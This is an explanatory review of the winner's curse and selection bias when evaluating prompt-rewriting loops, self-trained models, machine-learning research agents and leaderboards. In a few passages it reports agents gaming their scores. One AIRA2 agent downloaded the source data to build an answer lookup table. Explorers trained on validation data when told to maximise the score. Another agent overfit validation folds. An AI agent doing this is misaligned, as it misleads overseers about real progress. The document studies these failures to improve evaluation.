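These success rates sound worse than they are, because they depend on inflated effects. Replicators choose a sample size that gives them high power, meaning a high chance of a significant result, if the original effect is correct. According to *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022), the intended power in the psychology project averaged 92%. If the true effect is half the reported one, a replication designed for 92% power has only a 39% chance of success. In the 2026 project, the median power was 99.6%, but this falls to about 45% if the true effect is 40% as large as reported. Many "failed" replications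 may therefore concern real but smaller effects. But a success rate near one half would also result if half the effects were as large as reported and the other half were zero, so the rate alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

The size of the original studies determines how much of the drop from 0.25 to 0.10 comes from selection on noise. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 100 people estimates it with a standard error of about 0.1, so only results above roughly 0.2 are significant, and those average 0.25. The significance filter would then explain the whole drop. With 400 people, the significant results average 0.14, and the filter would explain only about a quarter of the drop.

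Most of this filtering happened before the replicators chose their claims. They picked only positive claims, but when they checked every claim in 200 papers, 90% were already significant. A study of 100 people reaches significance only 17% of the time when the true correlation is 0.10. If many of the original studies were like that, many failures must have stayed unpublished, or researchers must have tried several analyses and kept the best. Both select on noise, so in this field it makes little sense to divide the drop between the winner's curse and selective publication.

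Some of the results need another explanation. In almost 10% of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction, whereas chance alone would produce about 2.5% if the true effects were all zero. Either the original studies had the wrong sign, which can happen when they are small, or the true effect differed between the two settings. Different conditions may also explain why the San Jose job-training programme did worse at its new sites.

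Poor implementation by the replicators is harder to measure. Replications that used existing data sets, and so could not have run an experiment badly, succeeded about as often as those that collected new data. But replicators using existing data still had other choices to make, and the two groups covered different disciplines, so this comparison is weak evidence.

The share of papers that replicated also depends on the definition of success, ranging from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions the project applied. The highest figure comes from pooling each original result with its replication and testing the combination. Pooling keeps part of the original's bias, as averaging an old score with a new one does, so the replication results alone are a better guide to the true effects.

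## Experiments with language models that rewrite their own instructions

When a replication finds a smaller effect, researchers can rarely tell how much of the drop comes from selection, because the rejected results are missing and the conditions may have changed. They can measure the effect of selection more cleanly when language models rewrite their own instructions, because they have every candidate set of instructions, including the rejected ones, and can score each on new items from the same source.

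These systems work in a loop. A model reads its current instruction and some of the mistakes it made using that instruction, then writes several new versions. A program scores them on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The next round starts from the winner. The score used to pick the winner is also recorded in the system's logs as progress.

### The set-up

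Hu and Tang ran several hundred such loops and published the results in October 2026. Most of them used Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, in its small versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The same model usually wrote the instructions and followed them. There were three tasks:

- TREC: sort questions into 50 types according to the kind of answer they ask for.
- Banking77: sort bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request.
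- GSM8K: solve word problems in grade-school mathematics.

Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received four of its mistakes and wrote four rewrites, with a limit of under 120 words each. The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 items and stayed the same throughout a run. The held-out set was another 600 items that the loop never used.

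Each answer on a 16-item selection set is worth 6.25 points. The noise in a rewrite's measured gain had a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 11 points with 16 items and 1 to 3 points with 256. The 600 held-out items measured the same gain to within 1.5 to 2 points.

### Most rewrites did harm

In some runs Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and on average they lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. The figures changed little when a larger model with 14 billion parameters wrote the rewrites.

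Most of the changes that a loop of this kind chooses among are therefore harmful, and keeping only the changes that appear to help exaggerates the gains of harmful ones most.

### Reported and real accuracy

Before the first run of their main study, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses and a plan. They used eight random seeds for each of four combinations of model and task. The table gives the results for the simplest rule, which accepts the best rewrite whenever it scores higher than the current instruction. Inflation refers to the final instruction, and all figures are in percentage points.

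| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On GSM8K, the larger set cut the inflation to a quarter, as the normal formula predicts for equally good candidates. In the other three cases, it cut the inflation to less than a quarter.

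The hypothesis that more items would reduce inflation had the most support. The reduction was statistically significant in three cases and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. A second hypothesis, that more items would produce better instructions, held on TREC but not on GSM8K. The third was that loops with 16 items would make the model worse on Banking77, as they had in earlier trial runs. These loops ended only 0.6 points below where they started, which could easily be chance, while their selection-set scores rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses concerned stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, and neither held.

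### How well the normal model predicted the bias

Hu and Tang tested how well the normal formula predicts the share of a winner's lead that is real. They split the held-out items into two parts and simulated selection by picking the best rewrite of each round on the first part. They then measured its lead over the round's average on both parts, treating the lead on the second part as the true one. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real, depending on the model and task.

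Across nine combinations and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the normal model's estimates of the real share were off by 6.4 percentage points on average. Using the actual distribution of the rewrites' effects reduced the error to 3.4 points. The normal model's estimates were too high when a few rewrites failed catastrophically. Such failures widen the spread of true effects, which makes the candidates look easier to tell apart, but they don't help distinguish the good rewrites from one another.

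This check took the model's inputs from the same runs that the model was predicting. A harder test used the main study's loops, with a prior from separate pilot runs. It covered the 72 rewrites that loops accepted in their first round, when no earlier choice had used the selection set. The prediction includes the extra bias from accepting only apparent improvements.

| Selection items | Observed overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
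|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The close agreement at 16 items is partly luck. The prediction was 4 points too high for the 1.5B model on TREC and 6 points too low on Banking77, and these errors offset each other. Each comparison uses only four to six accepted rewrites, so the data support the predictions as a guide to the average but give little evidence of how accurate they are for a particular task.

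### Why a lucky instruction is hard to replace

The current instruction usually has an inflated score, and new instructions have to beat that score on the same items. This may make the current instruction hard to replace, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in.

Suppose a model answers 75% of all items correctly with its current instruction, but got 14 of the 16 selection items right, two more than expected. A rewrite that raises accuracy to 80% must then get at least 15 right to win. If the two scores are independent, this happens only 14% of the time. If the current instruction had scored the expected 12, the rewrite would have won 60% of the time. In practice the scores are somewhat correlated because both instructions are tested on the same items, which weakens the effect.

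With 16 items, and allowing for the starting instruction's luck, inflation rose from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. The measured gains from changes accepted later in a run were too high by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points the model would predict for fresh items. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because a challenger's measured gain is reduced by the luck of the instruction it has to beat.

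It is less clear whether lock-in blocks real progress. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, 16% of the rewrites from rounds 11 to 20 beat the current instruction on the held-out items, but only 1.7% beat it on the selection set. Nearly all of the missed improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 600 items.

Lock-in may be useful when most changes are harmful. In one small comparison on TREC, with three runs of each kind, loops that drew a fresh selection set every round accepted 33 changes, against 16 for loops that kept the same set. The fresh-set loops ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points against 21.3. Fresh items remove the old winner's advantage, but they also give every harmful rewrite a new chance to score well by luck.

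### Stricter acceptance rules

The obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with the simple one:

- A significance test at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm, which picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule, which shrinks each measured gain using the results of a pilot run and accepts the best rewrite only if its corrected gain is positive.

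None of the alternatives to the simple rule improved whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below the simple rule on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below the simple rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

The significance test was far too strict for so few items. A rewrite could pass only if it corrected at least five wrong answers, and more than five if it also made any right answers wrong. In 32 runs the test accepted three changes, none of them harmful. The simple rule accepted 69, of which 19 were harmful on the held-out items. It still finished 7 and 12 points ahead of the test on the two TREC settings because its good changes brought large gains.

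For single decisions on fresh items, the Bayesian rule beat the simple rule by 0.77 points per decision with 16 items, mainly because it accepted 8% of changes instead of 44%. In a complete run, the current instruction's inflated score may already make the simple rule accept fewer changes, which would leave less to gain from a stricter rule.

### Two prompt optimizers

A loop that starts from one poor sentence can improve easily, so Hu and Tang also restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a good instruction it had written in an earlier run. With 16 selection items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. They added half of these runs after the first results were in, so the significance tests are only exploratory,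 but both halves showed the same pattern.

They then tested two existing prompt optimizers, programs that search for better instructions. GEPA uses a model's failures to rewrite the instruction and builds up a pool of versions. MIPROv2 generates a fixed set of instructions at the start and searches among them. Both return the version that scores best on the selection set, called the validation set in both programs. The table compares the gain in that score with the gain on the 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs.

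| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The reported gains are internal validation scores, not the optimizers' published results. The paper that introduced GEPA reports accuracy on separate test sets, which this bias does not affect. The table shows how someone who runs an optimizer can overstate the improvement by relying on the validation score it displays.

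GEPA did not find worse instructions with a small validation set. The GEPA runs in the table all had a budget of 1,000 scored answers, and a smaller set lets the optimizer try more versions within that budget. In longer runs with 2,250 scored answers, GEPA collected 91 versions with 16 validation items and 9 with 256, and the real gains were still about equal. MIPROv2, however, chose from nearly identical proposals with both set sizes, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC. A small validation set can therefore be reasonable for searching, even though its scores measure the result poorly.

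The normal formula was also less accurate here than for first-round rewrites. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. GEPA uses the same validation items to decide which versions to develop further, so luck accumulates over many choices, but the formula accounts for only one choice.

All of these experiments used models small by current standards, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The candidates were written instructions, and a simple rule could check every answer. Hu and Tang did not test computer code or multi-step agents, such as those that train other models. Such agents' results vary more from run to run, which would make the curse larger if the candidates' true quality varied by the same amount. But most published benchmarks have far more than 16 items, so the inflation of 13 to 20 points should not be applied to them.

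### Checking the result on untouched items

A small held-out set corrected the loops' reports much more than the stricter rules improved the loops themselves. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored two instructions, the first and the current one, on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 extra answers, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 selection items needs to score its candidates.

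Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' own reports were 10.8 points too high on average. Their typical error, the square root of the average squared error, was 15.5 points. The 64 new items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This error is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so a single run's estimate remains unreliable. Measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

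Shrinkage needs no new items, but it worked less well. It reduced the average bias to 0.7 points, but the typical error only to 10.7. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on the other two tasks. Shrinkage estimates noise from the differences between rewrites in the same round, so it misses any luck that they all share.

### SIREN and the value of a whole procedure

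The held-out items above measure one finished instruction. A developer who will tune many systems may prefer to know how well the tuning procedure does on average. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a protocol called SIREN for this purpose:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Split a separate pool of test items randomly into two halves.
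3. Use one half to give each candidate a weight, with more weight for higher scores, and measure the weighted mix on the other half.
4. Repeat the split ten times, average the results, and compute a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the weights as well as in the scores.

A simulation shows the bias that SIREN is meant to remove. Every candidate had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and the test had 500 items. The best score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. The formula for normally distributed noise gives about 1.6 and 4.3 points, excluding the noise that candidates share from answering the same items. A system with 50 candidates outscored an equally good system with three candidates 94% of the time. SIREN's estimates were off by at most 0.3 points on average.

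Zhang and colleagues also tuned 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They used two tuning methods and four budgets, which gave 176 cases. The top candidate's score exceeded SIREN's target by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method. SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of the target.

Much of that gap comes from how SIREN's target is defined rather than from the winner's curse. In these experiments, a candidate that scored ten points higher than another received only about 11% more weight, so SIREN's target is close to the average quality of the shortlist. The best candidate would exceed that average even without measurement error. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the average error of the top score fell to 0.22 points, and SIREN's was −0.05. But the 0.22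 figure probably understates the winner's curse, because the calculation treats each candidate's score on the evaluation pool as its true value. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the bias than the MMLU-Pro results.

### Comparing with a model that never trained

Other systems improve themselves by changing the model's weights. In self-training, a model answers many questions and trains on the answers that pass some check. Researchers increasingly judge the result by which individual problems the model starts or stops solving. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this apparent change is noise in *Phantom Gains*. They ran the same evaluation on the self-trained versions of Qwen3-8B and on a copy without self-training, so any apparent change in the copy had to be measurement error.

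On 200 mathematics problems, with one answer to each, the untrained copy seemed to lose nine and gain six. The copy always chose its most likely next word, so its answers should have been identical each time. But the computers running the model process many requests together, and the grouping slightly changes the calculations. Sending the requests one at a time cut changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Judging each problem by 128 answers instead of one left one apparent loss and no gains.

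Selection also biases a popular measure of new ability, which counts the problems that the trained model solves at least once after the original model failed them in every attempt. By this measure, the untrained copy newly solved 7 of 25 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Picking the problems with the worst scores is the winner's curse in reverse, because the model failed some of them only through bad luck. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, it has about a 37% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts and about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128, without any training.

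Requiring two successes ruled out all seven of the copy's new problems, which had one success each, but the stricter measure still produced false gains. Across 110 comparisons among the study's 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, it credited that model with 5.8% of the unsolved problems. Xu and co-authors replaced the measure with a statistical test of each problem against all 11 evaluations together. When they held out each evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model, the test detected no improvement in any of them.

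With this test, some training effects remained. The original model almost never solved 22 of the AIME problems. Training on answers from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of them in each of three runs, while self-training improved results on at most two. Training on the stronger model's answers also raised overall accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Self-training on majority-vote answers changed it by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs that differed only in random seed. A team that reported only its best run would claim a gain of 3.3 points, when the average was 0.8. These results come from one model family and only three rounds of training, so longer self-training might do better.

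## Experiments with AI agents that do machine-learning research

An AI research agent tries out and scores whole machine-learning systems, much as a prompt-rewriting loop tries out and scores versions of one instruction. The agent receives a data set and a task, such as recognising individual whales in photographs. It writes a program to train a model, scores the model on validation data (the selection set), and then tries something else. After hours or days, it submits the model with the best validation score, and the evaluators measure that model on a hidden test set (the held-out set).

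Several of these experiments use MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Because the human results are on record, evaluators can give an agent a percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entries it beat.

### The selection gap

After a run, researchers can score all of the agent's models on the test set, including those it did not submit. The selection gap is the highest of these test scores minus the score of the model the agent submitted. Like regret, it measures how much the agent lost by not choosing the best model.

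The selection gap overstates that loss, however. The "best" model is the one with the highest test score, and because test scores are noisy too, that score is partly luck. Suppose an agent has trained ten equally good models, and noise in the test moves each one's rank by a standard deviation of two percentile points. The gap would average 3.1 points, although the agent lost nothing.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the gap for several ways of organising a search. A harness is the program that directs a language model's work. They gave the open model GLM 5.2 the same hardware and 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench competitions. The figures are average percentile ranks.

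| How the search proceeds | Model picked | Best model found | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Each attempt revises the latest one | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Each attempt revises the best one so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Attempts alternate between promising and neglected solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts (best-of-N) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

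The independent attempts produced models about as good as those from the long session, but the models submitted from them ranked five points lower. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods therefore came from choosing which model to submit.

The likely reason is that each independent attempt sets aside its own validation data, so the candidate with the easiest questions gains an advantage. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize this but did not test it directly.

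The researchers tried three remedies in 12-hour runs of independent attempts, where the gap was 5.4 points without any remedy. Starting every attempt from a common workspace with a ready-made validation method cut the gap to 2.0 points. Strict written guidelines on validation cut it to 3.8, and a hidden validation set prepared in advance cut it only to 4.5. The researchers caution that they had too few runs for strong conclusions.

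None of the remedies clearly improved the submitted models, whose average rank stayed between 61 and 64. The common workspace narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the rank of the best model found, from 68.0 to 63.3. A small gap is therefore a poor goal in itself. An agent that trains only one model, for example, always has a gap of zero.

More candidates can also widen the gap between the best model found and the model submitted. In 12-hour runs on 14 competitions of medium difficulty, using three parallel sessions raised the rank of the best model found from 63.2 to 70.4, but raised the rank of the submitted model only from 58.8 to 59.8. The gap grew from 4.4 to 10.6 points. In 24-hour runs with a slightly different set-up, the same change widened the gap much less, from 2.8 to 4.0 points.

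### AIRA2 and the search that stalled

Earlier research agents often got worse when they searched for longer. One was AIRA-dojo, which a team including several of AIRA2's developers described in 2025. Choosing its final model by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that earned a Kaggle medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Researchers usually blamed overfitting, meaning that the agents had fitted their models to quirks of the validation data.

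In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation. Their system, also called AIRA2, runs eight agents in parallel, each revising or combining solutions from a shared pool. In the older design, the agents split the data, wrote the scoring code and reported their own scores. For AIRA2, the researchers split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final model. A separate program scores every solution, and the agents see only the score.

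They ran the system on 30 competitions, three times each, with and without this hidden evaluation. The table gives the average percentile rank on the test set.

| Who evaluates | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate program, fixed hidden data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| The agents themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives smaller benefits of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours. The discrepancy matters little because each benefit has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the two sets of runs are independent.

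The evidence that the agents' results decline is weaker than the evidence that hidden evaluation helps. The paper reports that results peak early and then worsen when the agents evaluate themselves. But between 24 and 72 hours their average rank fell by only half a point, with a standard error above four, and their medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%, so it is safer to conclude that the search stalled. The hidden evaluation had also already added 16.5 points after three hours, so most of its benefit cannot come from preventing a late decline.

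Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the problem to noisy evaluation rather than memorised data. If the agents had been overfitting to the examples that guided the search, choosing the final model by its score on those examples should have given worse test results as the search went on. Test results kept improving, and choosing the model by its score on the untouched 10% instead made little difference.

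This is good evidence that the fixed set remained useful for choosing, but not that the scores on it were accurate, since the prompt-rewriting loops also made real progress on one task while their scores greatly overstated it. The comparison also changed several things at once, including the fixed split, the hidden answers and the external scoring, so the contribution of each is unknown.

In the harness study, a hidden validation set narrowed the gap by only about one point. The benefit was larger in AIRA2, possibly because its agents build on whatever scored well, so a lucky score misdirects later work as well as the final choice. When attempts are independent, scores affect only the final choice.

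Even with the hidden evaluation, AIRA2 picked a model that ranked about four points below the best one it had found. Some of that gap must come from noise in the test scores.

### A perfect score from a broken program

One failure shows how much damage a single bad evaluation can do. The task in the competition was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The score was log loss, which is zero for perfect predictions and higher for worse ones.

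An agent's program stored the correct outcomes as names but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and, instead of stopping with an error, returned a loss of 0.0 for any predictions. The search then treated an unremarkable model as the best possible. No later model could beat a loss of zero, so the error would have blocked all further progress.

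External scoring prevents this kind of error, but it cannot stop an agent from finding the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, where it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code and found a problem in five of the 11. In one of them, which used questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original data, extracted the answers and built a lookup table. It scored 100%, against a published best of 78%. The other six results came from legitimate methods, mostly on tasks that involved predicting properties of molecules.

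### Fitting six models almost perfectly

The clearest case of a search that improved only its validation score is in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate how well a model operates a computer without running it on every task, so they asked a coding agent to invent methods for picking 32 of 107 tasks and predicting a model's full score from them.

The agent had the results of six models. The evaluators validated each method by fitting it to five models, predicting the sixth, and repeating this for each model in turn. A seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, served as the test. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

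Picking the best of 34 unrelated methods could hardly have reduced the error this much by luck alone. The agent used each validation result to design the next method, and it had the full results of the six models it was trying to predict. With so few models, it could keep adjusting its methods until the predictions matched. A single held-out model is a noisy test, so the small rise in its error means little, but an improvement anywhere near the one in validation would have been visible.

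### What a validation–test gap measures

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) built *FML-bench*, a benchmark that keeps validation and test data strictly apart. They ran six agents three times on each of 18 research tasks, for a total of 324 runs, all using the language model GPT-5.4. Each agent had 100 steps per run and saw only validation results. The benchmark software then ran a single test on the program with the best validation result, so nobody could pick a lucky test score.

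For every run they record a validation–test gap. They measure the improvement over the starting program as a share of the measure's possible range, once on validation data and once on test data, and take the absolute difference. This is almost the same as overstatement but ignores the sign, so even an agent with no bias would show a gap. If the difference between its two gains averaged zero with a standard deviation of one point, the gap would average 0.8 points. To isolate the winner's curse, one would have to average the signed differences.

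The benchmark also counts any result worse than the starting program as zero improvement, which adds a small upward bias. With noise of one point, an agent that achieved nothing would show an average improvement of 0.4 points.

The simplest agent in the comparison keeps a change whenever the validation result improves. Its average test improvement was 0.192 of the possible range, nearly the same as the 0.193 of the best agent, which uses an elaborate tree search. A simple acceptance rule can therefore perform well on held-out data, as it did in the prompt-rewriting loops.

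### Why repeated use of a validation set can be dangerous

The formulas for the winner's curse assume that all the candidates exist before anyone sees a score, but a research agent uses earlier scores to design its next candidate. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. In the worst case, it overstates progress far more than picking the best of many independent results does.

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can predict, and an analyst submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 54%. The analyst can get a higher score by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then taking the majority answer to each question across all 100 sets. These combined answers will score about 60% on the validation set, but the same method will still be only 50% accurate on new questions.

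In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a "reusable holdout", held-out data that stays valid when analysts consult it repeatedly. It works because adaptively chosen models still generalise if only a limited amount of information flows from the data to the analyst. In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that updates a competitor's score only when a new submission beats their previous best. This rule would defeat the voting trick, because only about five of 100 sets of random guesses would beat all the earlier ones, and the analyst would learn almost nothing about the rest.

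### The description-length bound

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use this principle to explain why machine-learning research seems to overfit so little, despite years of work on the same benchmarks. They argue that successful strategies are short. A researcher may see thousands of scores but end up with a brief recipe, such as a type of network, a training method and a few settings.

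The bound behind this argument takes three steps:

1. For a model fixed in advance, the chance that its accuracy on n random validation examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
2. Suppose the validation data can influence the final model only through a message, and there are M possible messages. Then at most M different models can result. The chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most M times as large.
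3. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

The bound uses the number of possible messages, M, in place of the number of candidates, so it doesn't depend on how many models the agent tried or how cleverly it used their scores. For large M, the bound is close to √(2 ln M), the square-root rule from the discussion of competitors, multiplied by 1/(2√n), the largest standard deviation that the noise in an accuracy can have.

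The bound is weak when applied literally to text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The bound allows an error of almost 20 percentage points at 95% confidence for a 32-token message, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, since nearly all 32-token strings are nonsense that no agent would write. They treat the token count as a rough stand-in for the real amount of information.

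### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

The experiments tested the idea on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting incomes from census data. One agent, the explorer, searched for good models for up to several hundred rounds while seeing its validation scores. A second agent condensed the explorer's strategy into a short message. A third, the reproducer, received only that message and the training data, and had to rebuild the model.

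The explorers reached a new best validation score 41 times. With messages of 32 tokens, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, in 38 of the 41 cases. Reproducers that received an empty message did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the messages carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, the explorer's strategy made about 30 changes to the default settings. A message of 16 tokens was enough to reproduce its performance, but with eight tokens the results were much worse.

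In a second experiment, the explorer learned after each attempt only whether the model had beaten the previous best. In all eight tasks, explorers with this single bit of feedback did as well as or slightly better than those that saw full scores on held-out data.

The bound is much tighter here. The explorer could make at most 50 submissions, and the run stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall in about 14 million patterns. With 5,000 examples, this number of patterns limits the error to 4.7 points. A sharper calculation for accuracies gave limits between 0.6 and 2.5 points across the five classification tasks. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

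The explanation also implies that a short message should not be able to pass on gains that come from peculiarities of the validation data. Bertran and co-authors tested this by trying to make the explorers overfit. They gave the explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. For five tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200.

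The explorers responded by training on the validation data. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. In all 38 of these cases, reproducers with 128-token messages failed to match the explorer's validation score. They also failed in six of the other 64 cases, so the test produced few false positives.

These deliberate failures, in which the explorers trained on the answers, are very different from scores inflated by chance. The reproduction test flags only differences of 5% or more, so if a model scores 94%, a reproducer can score nearly 4.7 points lower and still pass. With 5,000 validation examples, the standard error of such a score is only about 0.34 points, so even the best of 1,000 equally good models would look just 1.1 points too good. The test would miss a winner's curse of that size. The small differences between the explorers'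 own validation and held-out scores are more direct evidence that selection did little harm.

Another possible objection is that the language model memorised the validation data during its own training, in which case information could have bypassed the short message. The steady improvement over many rounds is evidence against this, but a test on data collected after the model's training would be more conclusive.

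### When selection does harm

The experiments look contradictory until one compares how they produced their scores.

| Experiment | Data behind each score | Who controls the evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues, ordinary runs | At least 5,000 examples | Researchers | Validation and held-out scores stay close |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, hidden evaluation | A tenth of the labelled data | Researchers | Test results improve for 72 hours |
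| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, self-evaluation | Splits chosen by the agents | Agents | Test results stall after 24 hours |
| Brilliantov and colleagues, independent attempts | A separate split for each attempt | Agents | Selection gap of 6.8 points |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Six models | Researchers, but the agent has the data | Validation error vanishes, held-out error does not |

The size of the evaluation set explains much of the contrast with the prompt-rewriting loops. Going from 16 examples to 5,000 divides the noise by about 18. This would shrink the loops' inflation of 13 to 20 points to roughly one point, consistent with what Bertran and co-authors observed.

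The number of candidates explains less of the inflation. The search for task-selection methods tried only 34 candidates and failed completely, whereas explorers that trained models for hundreds of rounds showed almost no inflation. If all candidates are equally good, increasing their number from 34 to 500 raises the expected bias by less than 50%. Extra candidates did more harm in the harness study, where each could bring its own validation data and errors.

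Control over the evaluation can matter more than both. An agent that has the validation answers or writes the scoring code can get a high score without luck. In three of the deliberately overfitted tasks, the explorers trained on the validation sets even though these were kept at full size. More validation data reduces noise, but it doesn't stop an agent that has the answers from using them.

The reassuring results come from fixed, hidden and fairly large evaluation sets. Hambardzumyan and co-authors warn that real overfitting could still appear when agents get more computing time. The confidence limits from one-bit feedback hold only for the 50 submissions and seven improvements fixed beforehand.

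### The agents are candidates too

Developers of research agents compete for the highest score on MLE-bench, so the winner's curse can affect the comparison between agents as well as each agent's choice of model. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that published results usually come from agents using different language models and hardware, and rarely from more than three runs per task. They add that a new system's lead can be smaller than the variation between runs.

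The researchers compared four published harnesses with their own plain session under equal conditions. With GLM 5.2, the plain session earned a medal in 62.5% of cases and the best published harness in 47.1%. No published harness was significantly better than the plain session with any of the leading language models they tried. Selection on noise may explain part of the harnesses' lack of advantage, but the older harnesses also made up for weaknesses that newer language models no longer have, and the plain session may have benefited from more careful tuning.

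Their second benchmark, NatureBench, asks agents to beat published scientific results. Agents can query its evaluation service as often as they like, and only the best score in each run counts, so the same test set is used both to choose the result and to measure it. The plain session beat the published result on 22% of tasks with GLM 5.2 and 27% with another open model, Kimi K3. Some of these wins may be due to luck, although the benchmark excludes the narrowest ones by requiring a minimum margin of improvement.

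## What public leaderboards show

A public leaderboard ranks AI models by their average score on a shared set of tasks. The leader is selected and scored on the same tasks, so the winner's curse affects its score.

### The best score as the state of the art

Researchers usually treat the highest reported score as the state of the art, the level a new method has to reach. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) point out in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* that this score is only an estimate, and on average too high. In their simplest example, 1,000 programs each guess the results of 20 coin flips. Every program has a true accuracy of 50%, but there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 90% or more right.

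Their next example is closer to a real competition. A thousand programs, each with a true accuracy of 90%, take a test of 3,000 items, and the top score averages 91.7%. A newcomer with a true accuracy of 91.05% would be better than all of them by a margin that researchers normally call significant, but it would have only a 10% chance of matching that inflated top score.

If these programs are equally good and their errors are unrelated, the top score exceeds the best true accuracy by 1.7 points. The excess falls to 1.3 points if their true accuracies are spread evenly between 87.5% and 90%, to 1.4 if they are equally good but their errors are moderately correlated, and to 1.0 with both changes.

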